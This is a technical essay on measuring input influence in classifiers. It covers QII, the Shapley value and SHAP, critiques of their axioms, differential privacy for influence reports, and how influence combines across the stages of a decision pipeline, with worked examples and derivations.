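The distrust of additivity goes back to *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015), which Anupam Datta and Yair Zick, who also worked on the 2016 paper, wrote with Amit Datta and Ariel Procaccia. The paper looks for a measure of influence that uses only a set of records and the decision on each. It requires a stronger kind of symmetry, under which relabelling an input's values, such as swapping "male" and "female", does not change the input's measured influence.

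They proved that any measure with this symmetry, dummy and additivity gives every input zero influence. If a classifier approves exactly one possible record, then by symmetry input $i$ has the same influence on it whichever value $i$ has in that record. Adding up such classifiers, one for each value of $i$ with the rest of the record the same, gives a sum that doesn't depend on $i$, so by dummy $i$ has zero influence on the sum. By additivity, this zero is the sum of the influences of $i$ on the separate classifiers, which are equal, so each is zero. Every classifier is a sum of classifiers that approve one record, so by additivity $i$ has no influence on any classifier.

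The proof doesn't affect the Shapley value in the 2016 paper. That value comes from a game about which inputs the analyst replaces, and its symmetry condition is about swapping inputs, not relabelling their values.

The 2015 paper replaces additivity with a weaker property, which lets one add up results from separate groups of records with the same decision. Only one measure then remains, up to a constant factor:

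$$\chi_i=\sum_{a}\sum_{b}|v(a_{-i},b)-v(a)|.$$

Here $v(a)$ is the decision on record $a$, and $(a_{-i},b)$ is the same record with input $i$ set to $b$. The formula counts how often changing one input changes the decision, using only records in the dataset. When every input has two values and all combinations are present, it equals the Banzhaf index up to scaling. In the three-coin example, the scores for A, B and C are 6, 2 and 2, the number of records in which each coin is pivotal.

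They tested it on Google's advertising with 1,200 simulated users who differed in gender, age and language. The highest influence for any one advertisement was 0.167, which was the influence of language on an advertisement in Spanish. QII extends this measure by accounting for how common each record is in the population and by allowing several inputs to be changed together.

### Reports for individuals

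To show what a person can learn from the Shapley value, Datta and colleagues computed reports for people with surprising results. They measured each input's influence on the probability of a positive classification, so a negative value means that the input counted against a positive classification.

Mr X is a 23-year-old from Vietnam who repairs things for a living, left school in 11th grade and has never married. The classifier put him in the low-income class, even though he had capital gains of $14,344 and only 2.1% of people in the data with gains above $10,000 have a low income. According to the report, his marital status, relationship (his place in the household) and education counted most against him, though he might suspect his ethnicity or country of origin.

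Mr Z comes from the survey of young Americans. He is a black man born in 1984 with no history of drug use or smoking, both strong predictors of arrest. The classifier still predicted that he had been arrested. Race, birth year and gender influenced the prediction most, and Datta and colleagues conclude that the classifier actively uses race.

That conclusion is sound because, as with unary QII, an input that the program never reads gets zero, so a value clearly different from zero shows that the program reads the input. Mr X's report is harder to use because he can't learn from it whether more education would have put him in the high-income class, or how much more he would need. By efficiency, his values sum to minus the share of the population classified as high-income. Everyone classified as low-income has the same total, and their reports differ only in how they divide it among the inputs.

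### Estimation and run times

Computing the exact Shapley value for 13 inputs requires a separate average over replacement records for each of 8,192 sets. Sampling takes much less computation. The analyst draws a random order of the inputs and a random second person, replaces the inputs that come before $i$ with that person's values, and checks whether also replacing $i$ changes the decision. The average over many draws approaches the Shapley value. Drawing random sets instead of random orders gives the Banzhaf index.

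For quantities between 0 and 1, Datta and colleagues show that an estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of samples exceeds

$$\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is about 18,400 samples. The 37,000 mentioned earlier comes from a looser bound, $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2}<0.05$, where $n$ is the number of samples. But replacing an input can change a decision in either direction, so each sample for a Shapley value is −1, 0 or 1. For this wider range, the tighter bound requires about 74,000 samples. With 37,000, the error is at most about 0.014 with the same confidence, which is small enough to rank the main inputs in a report like Mr Z's.

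On an ordinary computer, computing the Shapley values for a report took 6.9 seconds for logistic regression, 7.8 seconds for the decision tree, 9.3 seconds for the forest, and 2,522 seconds (42 minutes) for the support vector machine. The Banzhaf index took about as long. Both measures took roughly eight to ten times as long as average QII for the same classifier.

### QII and SHAP

Attributions based on the Shapley value became common through SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. SHAP explains a prediction $f(x)$ by assigning each input a share of the difference between $f(x)$ and the average prediction. The shares are the Shapley values of a game in which $w(S)$ is the expected prediction given only the inputs in $S$.

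*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) compares QII with SHAP. SHAP's definition uses the conditional approach from the previous section, which draws the unknown inputs from people who share the known ones. But KernelSHAP, a widely used algorithm for computing SHAP, fills in the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, as QII does. Kumar and colleagues still see a slight difference between KernelSHAP and QII, because they describe QII as drawing each replaced input separately. However, the 2016 definition of set QII copies all the replaced inputs from one person, as KernelSHAP does.

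In fact, for an individual's score the two methods estimate the same number. QII starts with the full record and replaces inputs, while SHAP starts with nothing known and fills them in. If $v$ is the QII game for the score and $w$ is the SHAP game with independent redraws, then

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=w(N\setminus S)-w(N\setminus(S\cup\{i\})).$$

Input $i$ therefore adds the same amount in one order of replacement as it does in SHAP in the reverse order, so the two methods give the same value when averaged over all orders. QII is still more general, because its quantity of interest can also be a group's approval rate or the gap between groups. But objections to SHAP with independent redraws also apply to the Shapley version of QII.

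### Whether the axioms suit explanation

Kumar and colleagues argue that the Shapley value solves the problem of dividing money, which differs from the problems of people who want explanations. In one of their examples, a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero. The expected product is zero until the last input is known, so the Shapley value divides the credit equally among the inputs. If the inputs are 10 and 0.5, each gets 2.5 of the output of 5.

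This division of credit seems fair enough, because replacing either number with its average would reduce the product to zero. But it doesn't help someone decide which input to change, because adding 1 to the smaller number raises the output by 10, while adding 1 to the larger raises it by only 0.5.

Their other example has a single input $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score is $2-(x-1)^2$. The average score is 0. Someone with $x=1$ gets a score of 2, so the input has a Shapley value of +2. That person might conclude that a higher $x$ would raise their score further, but 2 is the maximum, so any change in $x$ would lower the score.

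Kumar and colleagues also draw on research about how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they care about some comparisons more than others. The Shapley value averages over a huge number of comparisons, most of which nobody asked about. The 2016 framework partly answers this objection, because an analyst can take all the replacement values from one person, such as Mr X's neighbour, and explain why Mr X got a different result. Kumar and colleagues reply that the effect of changing one input to the neighbour's value is still only one of the numbers in the average. That's true, but an analyst can compute that number directly as a unary QII.

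In a 2020 study, researchers built classifiers that discriminated against real people but appeared unbiased on the unrealistic records that KernelSHAP generates. QII generates similar records, so a company could probably use the same method to hide discrimination from auditors who rely on QII.

### Irrelevant inputs that rank first

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang make a more radical criticism. They call an input relevant to a decision if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee that decision, whatever the other inputs are. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports cases in which irrelevant inputs have larger Shapley values than relevant ones, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for yes/no functions with any number of variables.

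Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four inputs that are each 0 or 1. The classifier returns 1 if the first input is 0 and exactly one of the others is 1. When all four inputs are 0, it returns 0. It would do so whatever the first input was, because the other three are 0, so the first input is irrelevant to this result. Yet the first input has a Shapley value of 0.172 and the others have −0.120 each, so the irrelevant input has the largest absolute value.

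They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such inputs. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one record. A function counts toward that figure if any one of its 16 records has the problem, so the share of records affected is much lower. By their own counts, the problem occurred in about 10% of all records, and an irrelevant input ranked first in about 0.16%.

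A defender of the Shapley value can reply that it measures something different, namely how learning an input's value changes the expected output. The first input is 0, the only value that allows a result of 1. Learning this doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8, so it counts in favour of a 1 even though the classifier returned 0. Similarly, a clean criminal record can count in favour of an applicant whom the lender refuses for having no income. The ranking is still misleading for someone who wants a different result, because changing the first input would not change the result, while changing any one of the others would. Unary QII avoids this problem. If each value is equally likely, it gives the first input 0 and the others 1/2 each.

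*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example where the Shapley values are harder to defend. A model has two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It returns 1 whenever the first input is 1. If the first is 0, it returns 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. When both inputs are 1, only a change to the first can affect the output, but the first gets a Shapley value of 0 and the second gets 0.25. The first gets 0 because learning it raises the expected output by 0.25 if the second is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if the second is known, and these effects cancel.

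Choosing a different quantity of interest solves this problem. If the analyst measures the probability that the output changes instead of the output itself, the first input gets 1/2 and the second gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues similarly now attribute the problem to the game that SHAP uses, not to the Shapley value, and propose "corrected SHAP scores" with a game based on the logical definition of relevance. One such game gives a set of inputs the value 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. In the example with four inputs, the three relevant ones then get 1/3 each and the irrelevant one gets 0.

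The drawback is that the guarantee must hold for every combination of values, so an input can count as relevant because the classifier behaves oddly on a single combination that no real person could have. QII also tests such combinations, but it weights them by how often the redraw produces them.

Others are looking for replacements too. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests a different family of measures derived from the Shapley value to address SHAP's theoretical drawbacks, and *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) uses both indices. Acharya and de Raaij's lecture notes from Procaccia's 2026 Harvard course still present the Shapley value as a popular tool, and describe an ongoing discussion about how to remove an input from a record. That discussion is also about how to define the game rather than which formula to use.

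### Guessing what a model does nearby

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what one can infer from an attribution about how a model behaves near a particular person, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. Their theorem covers every method that is complete (also called efficient) and linear, including SHAP. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function.

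Suppose a user sees the attribution and tries to tell which of two behaviours the model has near the applicant. Let the specificity be the probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the probability of correctly recognising the second, each for the worst case among the possible models. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 1/2 for both, so no way of interpreting the attribution guarantees a better result than guessing.

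In a model that scores applicants on income alone, the attribution to income is the applicant's score minus the average score. Changing how the model treats incomes far from the applicant's changes the average but not the scores at nearby incomes. Such changes can make the attribution positive, negative or zero, so it doesn't show whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant. With a single input, unary QII is the same difference, so giving up efficiency doesn't avoid this problem.

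The theorem requires a flexible class of models, such as neural networks, and a numerical output that can vary continuously. It therefore applies to the Shapley version of QII for a credit score but not directly to a yes/no decision. It is also a worst-case result, so SHAP might be more reliable on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. In almost all experiments, SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether to raise or lower an input and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler methods that use only the model's outputs for inputs close to the person's sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not on images.

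They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model. Provided that the output can't change too steeply, they calculate that roughly 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%. The test would detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. It uses fewer queries than the 37,000 samples behind Mr X's report. An auditor with the access that QII assumes can already query the model this way, by raising Mr X's education in steps and running the classifier each time.

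The objections weaken Mr X's report much more than Mr Z's. Mr X can't learn what to change from a large Shapley value, and a value of zero wouldn't prove that an input is harmless, since positive and negative effects can cancel. But none of these results undermines the conclusion that the program uses race if race has a clearly non-zero value.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are strongly correlated. The proof starts from the fact that retraining a classifier can produce an equally good model that relies on different inputs. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run may produce a model that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to differ between them, even if hardly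 any decisions change. An auditor who tests one finished classifier doesn't have this problem, but has to repeat the test after every retraining.

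## What an influence report makes transparent

QII describes how a system behaves, whereas transparency depends on what people can find out about that behaviour. QII is therefore not a transparency score, although Bower and colleagues wrote of "measuring transparency" by input influence. If the moving company published its source code, everyone could see how it hires, but lifting ability would still have an average QII of 0.48. A lender that refuses everyone has a QII of zero for every input, even though no rule is easier to understand. For an auditor who suspects discrimination, a zero for gender may be the most useful number in the report.

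Datta and colleagues use QII more modestly, to answer a "transparency query" such as how much race influenced a decision. A transparency report is a collection of such answers. A claim about how transparent a system is requires a further step.

One way to judge what a report makes transparent is to count a question as settled if the answer is the same for every system that would produce that report. This definition doesn't come from the literature. Suppose the moving company reports an average QII of 0.48 for lifting ability and zero for everything else. A reader can conclude that changing an applicant's gender alone would never change the decision. But they can't tell whether the company hires people who can lift 50 kilograms or people who can't, because both rules give the same average QII. Reporting the influence of lifting ability on women's approval rate would settle this, since it is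 −0.2 under the first rule and +0.2 under the second.

By this standard, a report's transparency is the set of questions it answers, and one report is better than another if it answers all the same questions and at least one more. Often neither is better, because one answers the applicant's question and the other answers the regulator's, so transparency can't be reduced to a single number.

Equating transparency with accuracy about which inputs the system uses is another option, but it doesn't help anyone say how transparent a particular system is, because accuracy is a property of the measuring method. In the experiment in which Datta and colleagues withheld gender, QII correctly identified which inputs the system used when correlations didn't. But QII is just as accurate for a convoluted classifier as for a simple one.

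One can also look at what readers can do with a report, such as predict the system's next decision or contest the last one. This is closest to what people want from transparency, but the result depends on the reader as well as the system, and measuring it requires experiments.

The 2017 question about pipelines has two parts. The first, whether influence is cumulative, concerns how stage influence relates to end-to-end influence. Answering it requires accurate measurements but no theory of transparency. The second, whether information about the final decision is "sufficient", requires a list of questions, because information can only be sufficient for answering something. Experiments with readers can then show whether people find the answers that a report contains.

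### Four choices behind every report

Datta and colleagues describe a "transparency schema" of four choices that determine a report. Two of them are the quantity of interest, such as one person's outcome or the gap between two groups, and the intervention distribution, which supplies the replacement values. These values can come from the whole population or from one fixed record. With a fixed record, QII measures the influence of differing from that record.

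The analyst must also choose a difference measure. Subtraction works when the quantity of interest is a number. If a system makes partly random decisions, the quantity of interest may be a probability distribution, and the analyst needs to measure the distance between two distributions. An aggregation method, such as the Shapley value, then combines an input's marginal influences over different sets of other inputs.

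An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A lender approves anyone who has at least two of the following: a high income, a long credit history and their own home. One applicant owns her home but has a low income and a short credit history, so the lender refuses her. Her neighbour has a high income, a short history and her own home, so the lender approves her. Among all applicants, 20% have a high income, 60% have a long history and 50% own a home, and these facts are independent. The table gives each input's influence on the refusal.

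| Input | One input redrawn from all applicants | One input set to the neighbour's value | Shapley value with redraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.2 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Credit history | 0.6 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Home ownership | 0 | 0 | −0.16 |

In the first report, credit history matters most, because a random applicant is likely to have a longer one. In the second, only income matters, because the two neighbours differ in nothing else. These two reports use the same quantity of interest, difference measure and aggregation, and differ only in where the replacement values come from. The third uses a different aggregation, and home ownership goes from being irrelevant to counting against the refusal.

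Strobel (2019), in *Aspects of Transparency in Machine Learning*, describes the problem of deciding which of several conflicting explanations to trust. That problem doesn't arise in this example, because all three reports are correct answers to different questions. The applicant would be misled only if the lender didn't tell her which question it had answered. A lender could still choose the question that suits it best, so a regulator has good reason to fix the four choices in advance.

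### The access required

A tester who redraws inputs has to control all of them, see the resulting decisions and have a dataset to draw the replacement values from. Comparing one person with another doesn't require a dataset. The applicant who asks about her neighbour needs only the two records and a way to run the lender's program.

Strobel regards even the ability to run the program on altered records as a strong assumption. With two colleagues, he developed influence measures that use only a set of records and the decision on each. He calls this approach more generic but less powerful. One relevant limitation is that two programs that made the same decisions on the available records must get the same influence scores, even if only one of them reads gender.

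To measure the stage influence of an input in a pipeline, a tester also has to control what the stage receives from earlier stages. If the stages belong to different organisations, each organisation has to cooperate.

### Protecting the people in the data

Replacement values come from real people's records, so a published influence score could reveal something about those people. Datta and colleagues address this with differential privacy, a guarantee that the published result would have been almost as likely if any one person's record had been different. Formally, a method $M$ that adds random noise to its results is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $A$ of possible results,

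$$P(M(D)\in A)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in A).$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. The noise needed depends on the score's sensitivity, which is the most the score can change when one record changes. Adding Laplace noise with an average magnitude of the sensitivity divided by $\varepsilon$ is enough to give the guarantee.

Most QII measures need little noise because they average over many people. The sensitivity is $1/|D|$ for an individual's outcome and $2/|D|$ for average QII, where $|D|$ is the number of records. Using the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index at most doubles the sensitivity. With the 32,561 people in the census data and $\varepsilon=1$, the noise in an average QII is typically about 0.00006, whereas the values for gender were between 0.012 and 0.044.

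The exception is influence on the gap between a group and everyone else. One person can noticeably change the approval rate of a small group, so the sensitivity is $2/n$ for a group of $n$ people who make up less than half of the data. Datta and colleagues defined the loss of utility as the fraction of times the noise exceeded 0.005, the point beyond which they considered a result useless. At $\varepsilon=1$, they report a loss of 0.08 for the 311 people recorded as American Indian or Eskimo and 0.13 for the 271 whose race was recorded as "other". For men and women the loss was negligible.

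These figures seem too low. Laplace noise of average size $2/n$ exceeds 0.005 with probability $e^{-0.0025n}$, which is about 0.46 for the group of 311 and 0.51 for the group of 271. By either set of figures, the reports are least reliable for small minorities, who may have particular reason to want them.

The 2016 paper doesn't discuss what happens when an organisation publishes several reports about the same people, such as one for each stage of a pipeline. The following derivation is standard. Suppose that two reports use independent noise and have guarantees $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$. If $p_D(a,b)$ is the probability (or density) of getting results $a$ and $b$ from dataset $D$, then

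$$p_D(a,b)=p_D(a)\,p_D(b)\le e^{\varepsilon_1}p_{D'}(a)\,e^{\varepsilon_2}p_{D'}(b)=e^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}\,p_{D'}(a,b).$$

The privacy losses add, so three stage reports with $\varepsilon=1$ each have a combined guarantee of only $\varepsilon=3$, which allows a result to be up to 20 times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another. The organisation could keep the total at 1 by giving each report $\varepsilon=1/3$, but each would then need three times as much noise.

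For average QII on the census data, this would hardly matter. But for the 1,039 people recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, the chance that a gap measurement is too noisy would rise from 7% for a single report to 42% for each of three. The problem would be worse in a filtering pipeline, because fewer members of the group reach the later stages.

### Leaked training data and hidden discrimination

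The guarantee also doesn't cover what an explanation might reveal about the people whose records trained the classifier, because the sensitivity calculations change a record in the test data but keep the classifier fixed.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) studied this second risk in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*. They imagined an attacker who has a set of records and wants to know which were in the training data. Half of them were, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker uses the gradient to measure how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in each input. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training records, so low sensitivity suggests that a record was in the training data.

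The attack worked on data about shoppers and Texas hospital stays, where the models were far more accurate on their training data than on new cases. It did no better than guessing on the census data, where accuracy was 85% on both training data and new cases. Explanations that consist of influential training examples were much riskier because they reveal actual records. Members of minorities were especially exposed, since unusual records tend to have more influence on training.

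QII, by contrast, is a perturbation-based method, which means it queries the model on altered records. Shokri and colleagues attacked two such methods, though not QII, and did no better than guessing. One was LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for cases similar to the person's. Because LIME is slow, they tested it on models trained on only 1,000 records each, and the gradient attack also failed on the models trained on shopping data. The result for the hospital data is more convincing because the gradient attack succeeded there while the attack on LIME failed.

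Shokri and colleagues are not sure this resistance is good news. They suggest that such explanations may leak little because they rely on records unlike the model's training data, where its behaviour is unspecified. This reliance also lets a company hide discrimination from an audit, as in the 2020 study mentioned earlier, and they say this way of hiding it works against QII as well as LIME.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews several ways to make a discriminatory model appear fair to SHAP and LIME. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that the way a dataset encodes race can change how important race seems, and that someone could exploit this. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) proposes a method that withstood certain attacks of this kind in tests on credit scoring and criminal justice. Until such methods are better established,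 an auditor should give little weight to a low score for race if the company had a chance to tailor its system to the test.

### What readers can predict

Researchers call an explanation simulatable if it helps people predict what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which the reader predicts the output for a given case, from counterfactual simulation, in which the reader sees one case explained and predicts the output after part of the case changes. A refused applicant who wonders what to improve is attempting counterfactual simulation.

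In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), an evaluator received SHAP values for a forecasting model and had to predict whether a changed input would make the forecast higher, lower or about the same. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. But the correct answer was "higher" in 28 of the 60 cases, so always answering "higher" would have scored 47%. Adding a written explanation raised accuracy to 58%, which wasn't a significant improvement. The experiment had no condition without SHAP values, so it can't show how much they helped.

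In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), four language models tried to predict the outputs of another model that followed simple planted rules. Given only a separate score for each input, the four models confused rules that required several conditions with rules that required any one of them. Telling them whether pairs of inputs reinforced or weakened each other raised accuracy from 80% to 98% for one model and from 75% to 96% for another, but did little or nothing for the other two. The difference between these kinds of rules matters in hiring, where an applicant has to pass both the CV screening and the interview.

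Language models are imperfect substitutes for people, though. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds that the models can work out the answer without using the explanation.

Studies with people have mostly tested whether explanations improve their own decisions, which is a different skill. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each decided on eight loan applications with different kinds of AI help. Showing them how much each input contributed didn't make them more accurate than other forms of help did. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the AI's decision, improved accuracy, though participants found them harder to understand.

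The fraud-detection study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested a version of the Shapley value that copies all missing inputs from one person, as set QII does. This version had no significant effect on accuracy, clarity or confidence. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of over 1,500 people in which explanations made them more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, including wrong ones.

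### What readers can contest

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as having enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. It distinguishes this from recourse, which is about getting a better decision next time, and from justification, which is about whether anyone should use the system at all. An applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview has recourse, but no reason to think the rejection was a mistake.

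Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, also prove that several common types of explanation can reveal an error in a model without showing that the decision being explained is wrong. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. This looks wrong, and under certain conditions it proves that the model makes an error for someone similar to her, but the decision about her may still be correct. They think a version of the Shapley value would be even less useful for finding such errors, because it relies on the model's outputs for people very different from the applicant. QII has the same drawback when it redraws inputs from the whole population.

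Three kinds of evidence should persuade a decision-maker to reverse a decision. Equally good models may disagree about the person, the record may contain an error whose correction would change the result, or the model's inputs may have omitted relevant facts, such as drafts showing that a student accused of cheating wrote the essay.

QII can show whether an error in the record mattered if the analyst sets the disputed field to its correct value and reruns the program. This is a unary QII with a fixed intervention. The applicant needs to see her record and query the model, as Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. Huang and Grote similarly propose letting people test a limited number of changes they choose.

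An ordinary influence report can at least suggest which fields to check first. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations under the GDPR. Some found SHAP charts confusing or possibly misleading, but still considered them partly suitable for contesting a decision, because customers would know where to inquire further.

Discrimination is a different kind of complaint, because someone in Mr Z's position doesn't have to show that the prediction was wrong. If the law forbids using race, his report is already evidence for his case. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside challenges to the decision-maker's own principles, such as whether a police force may use race to predict arrests.

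## When influence adds up across stages

Bower and colleagues asked whether influence is cumulative across the stages of a pipeline. If it were, an auditor could test each stage separately and add up the results without running the whole process. For average QII, the sum of an input's stage influences is an upper limit on its end-to-end influence, which can be anywhere from zero up to that limit. For some other quantities of interest, the end-to-end influence can exceed the sum. The derivations and worked examples below are original, except where they name a source.

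### An upper limit for average QII

Take a pipeline with two deterministic stages, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Stage one reads the record $x$ and returns $f_1(x)$. Stage two reads the record and stage one's output, and returns the final decision $f_2(x,f_1(x))$. Let $x'$ be the record after the analyst has redrawn one input. Then the input's two stage influences, $a$ and $b$, and its end-to-end influence, $e$, are

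$$
\begin{aligned}
a&=P\big(f_1(x')\neq f_1(x)\big),\\
b&=P\big(f_2(x',f_1(x))\neq f_2(x,f_1(x))\big),\\
e&=P\big(f_2(x',f_1(x'))\neq f_2(x,f_1(x))\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

In $b$, stage two reads the new record but still gets stage one's old output. The claim is that $e\le a+b$.

To prove it, suppose that a redraw changes neither stage one's output nor what stage two returns when it gets the old output. Then $f_1(x')=f_1(x)$, and so

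$$f_2(x',f_1(x'))=f_2(x',f_1(x))=f_2(x,f_1(x)).$$

If neither stage change happens, the final decision stays the same. So the final decision can change only if at least one of the two stage changes happens, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities of the two stage changes.

The proof extends to any number of stages. If the final decision changes, some stage is the first whose output changes. Its inputs from earlier stages are unchanged, so the change in its output counts towards its stage influence. The end-to-end influence is therefore at most the sum of the stage influences.

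Mathematicians have known a closely related result for some time. In *Gowers Uniformity, Influence of Variables, and PCPs*, Samorodnitsky and Trevisan (2018) take several yes/no functions of the same bits, write each answer as 1 or −1, and multiply the answers together. They prove that a bit's influence on the product is at most the sum of its influences on the separate functions, and call this "just a simple union bound".

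If stage two doesn't read the input, then $b=0$ and $e\le a$, so the influence can't grow. This is always the case when stage two sees only stage one's output. It can also be the case when people make the decisions. *Better Together* (2025) describes a hiring pipeline in which applicants may interview with an AI, a recruiter draws up a shortlist, and a hiring manager interviews the people on it. One of its experiments randomized whether the recruiter saw a report on the AI interview. The hiring manager didn't know the assignments, so the report could affect hiring only through the shortlist. If the manager's decisions are otherwise consistent, the number of applicants whose final result changes because of the report can't exceed the number whose shortlisting changes.

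Consistency matters here because people and some programs decide partly at random. The proof still holds for such a program if the analyst reuses the same random numbers before and after the redraw. Otherwise some decisions will change even when the inputs stay the same.

### The same stage influences with different results

Suppose a company knows whether each applicant passed a test ($T$), has experience ($E$) and has good references ($R$). Each is true of half the applicants, and the three are independent. The company interviews anyone with $T$ or $E$, and hires any interviewee with $T$ or $R$.

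Redrawing the test result $T$ can change the interview decision only for the half of applicants without experience. The redrawn value differs from the original half the time, so $T$ has an average QII of 1/4 on the interview decision. By the same reasoning, it has an average QII of 1/4 on the hiring rule. Over the whole pipeline, the company hires anyone who passed the test or has both experience and references. The test result therefore matters for the three quarters of applicants who don't have both experience and references, and its end-to-end influence is 3/8. This is more than its influence at either stage but less than the sum of the two, which is 1/2.

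The influence of experience, by contrast, falls from 1/4 on the interview decision to 1/8 on the final outcome, because experience affects hiring only for people who failed the test and have references. Its influence on the hiring rule is zero.

The relationship between stage influence and end-to-end influence depends on how the two rules combine. In all four pipelines below, the company interviews anyone with $T$ or $E$, and $T$ has an average QII of 1/4 on each stage's rule.

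| Hiring rule | Who gets hired in the end | End-to-end influence of $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| not $T$, or $E$ | $E$ | 0 |
| $T$ or $E$ | $T$ or $E$ | 1/4 |
| $T$ or $R$ | $T$, or both $E$ and $R$ | 3/8 |
| $T$ or not $E$ | $T$ | 1/2 |

The last row reaches the upper limit because the test affects the interview decision only for people without experience and the hiring rule only for people with it, so no applicant's change counts twice. In the first row, the interview rule favours people who passed the test and the hiring rule favours people who failed it, and the two effects cancel exactly.

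So influence isn't cumulative even on the weaker reading, because a fixed rule for combining the stage figures would have to give four different results for the same pair of figures.

Cancellation can also be complete. Suppose that stage one outputs $T$, and stage two outputs the XOR of $T$ and stage one's output, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Stage two always outputs 0 because its two inputs are always equal. Yet $T$ has an influence of 1/2 on stage one, and 1/2 on stage two with stage one's output held fixed. The upper limit is the sum of these influences, 1, while the end-to-end influence is zero.

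This pipeline is artificial, but effects in opposite directions are common. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancy, which is also a cause of thrombosis. In one of Bower and colleagues' toy examples, a company interviews minority applicants at three times the majority's rate and then hires minority interviewees at a third of the majority's rate, so both groups have a 2% chance of getting the job.

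Someone who suspects discrimination may care about a stage influence even if it later cancels out. Pearl quotes a US court ruling in which the question is whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". In a pipeline, it isn't obvious whether "everything else" includes the decisions of earlier stages. If it does, the relevant measure is stage influence, which corresponds to what Pearl calls the natural direct effect. By that measure, a hiring manager who relied on a racially biased interview score, and on nothing else to do with race, would appear not to discriminate. Measuring end-to-end influence would reveal the bias in that case, but would miss discrimination in a pipeline where a second bias offset the first.

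### Adding scores and applying cutoffs

Influence does add up exactly when each stage awards points and the quantity of interest is the expected total. If the stages give record $x$ the scores $s_1(x)$ and $s_2(x)$, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\iota_{\text{total}}(i)&=\mathbb E[s_1(X)+s_2(X)]-\mathbb E[s_1(X_{-i}U_i)+s_2(X_{-i}U_i)]\\
&=\iota_{s_1}(i)+\iota_{s_2}(i).
\end{aligned}
$$

The Shapley values of the stages add up too, by the additivity axiom. This assumes that stage two computes its points from the record alone, without using stage one's score.

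For example, suppose a degree is worth 10 points at stage one and 5 at stage two, and 40% of applicants have one. Redrawing this field for an applicant without a degree raises her expected score by 4 points at stage one, 2 at stage two and 6 overall. The field's QII on her scores is therefore −4, −2 and −6.

With a cutoff, influence no longer adds up across stages. Suppose she has 50 points and the company hires anyone whose total is high enough. The table gives the chance that the redraw changes her result when only one stage receives the new value and when both do.

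| Points needed | Only stage one sees it | Only stage two sees it | Both see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 58 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 62 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a cutoff of 54, either increase is enough by itself, so adding the separate effects counts the same change twice. With a cutoff of 62, she needs both increases, so each separate effect is zero. Likewise, in the Bitcoin audit by Chaughule and colleagues, part of the risk score's effect appeared only when both paths changed together. These results are consistent with the upper limit, which includes any change in a stage's score, even one too small to affect the result. For her the limit is $0.4+0.4=0.8$.

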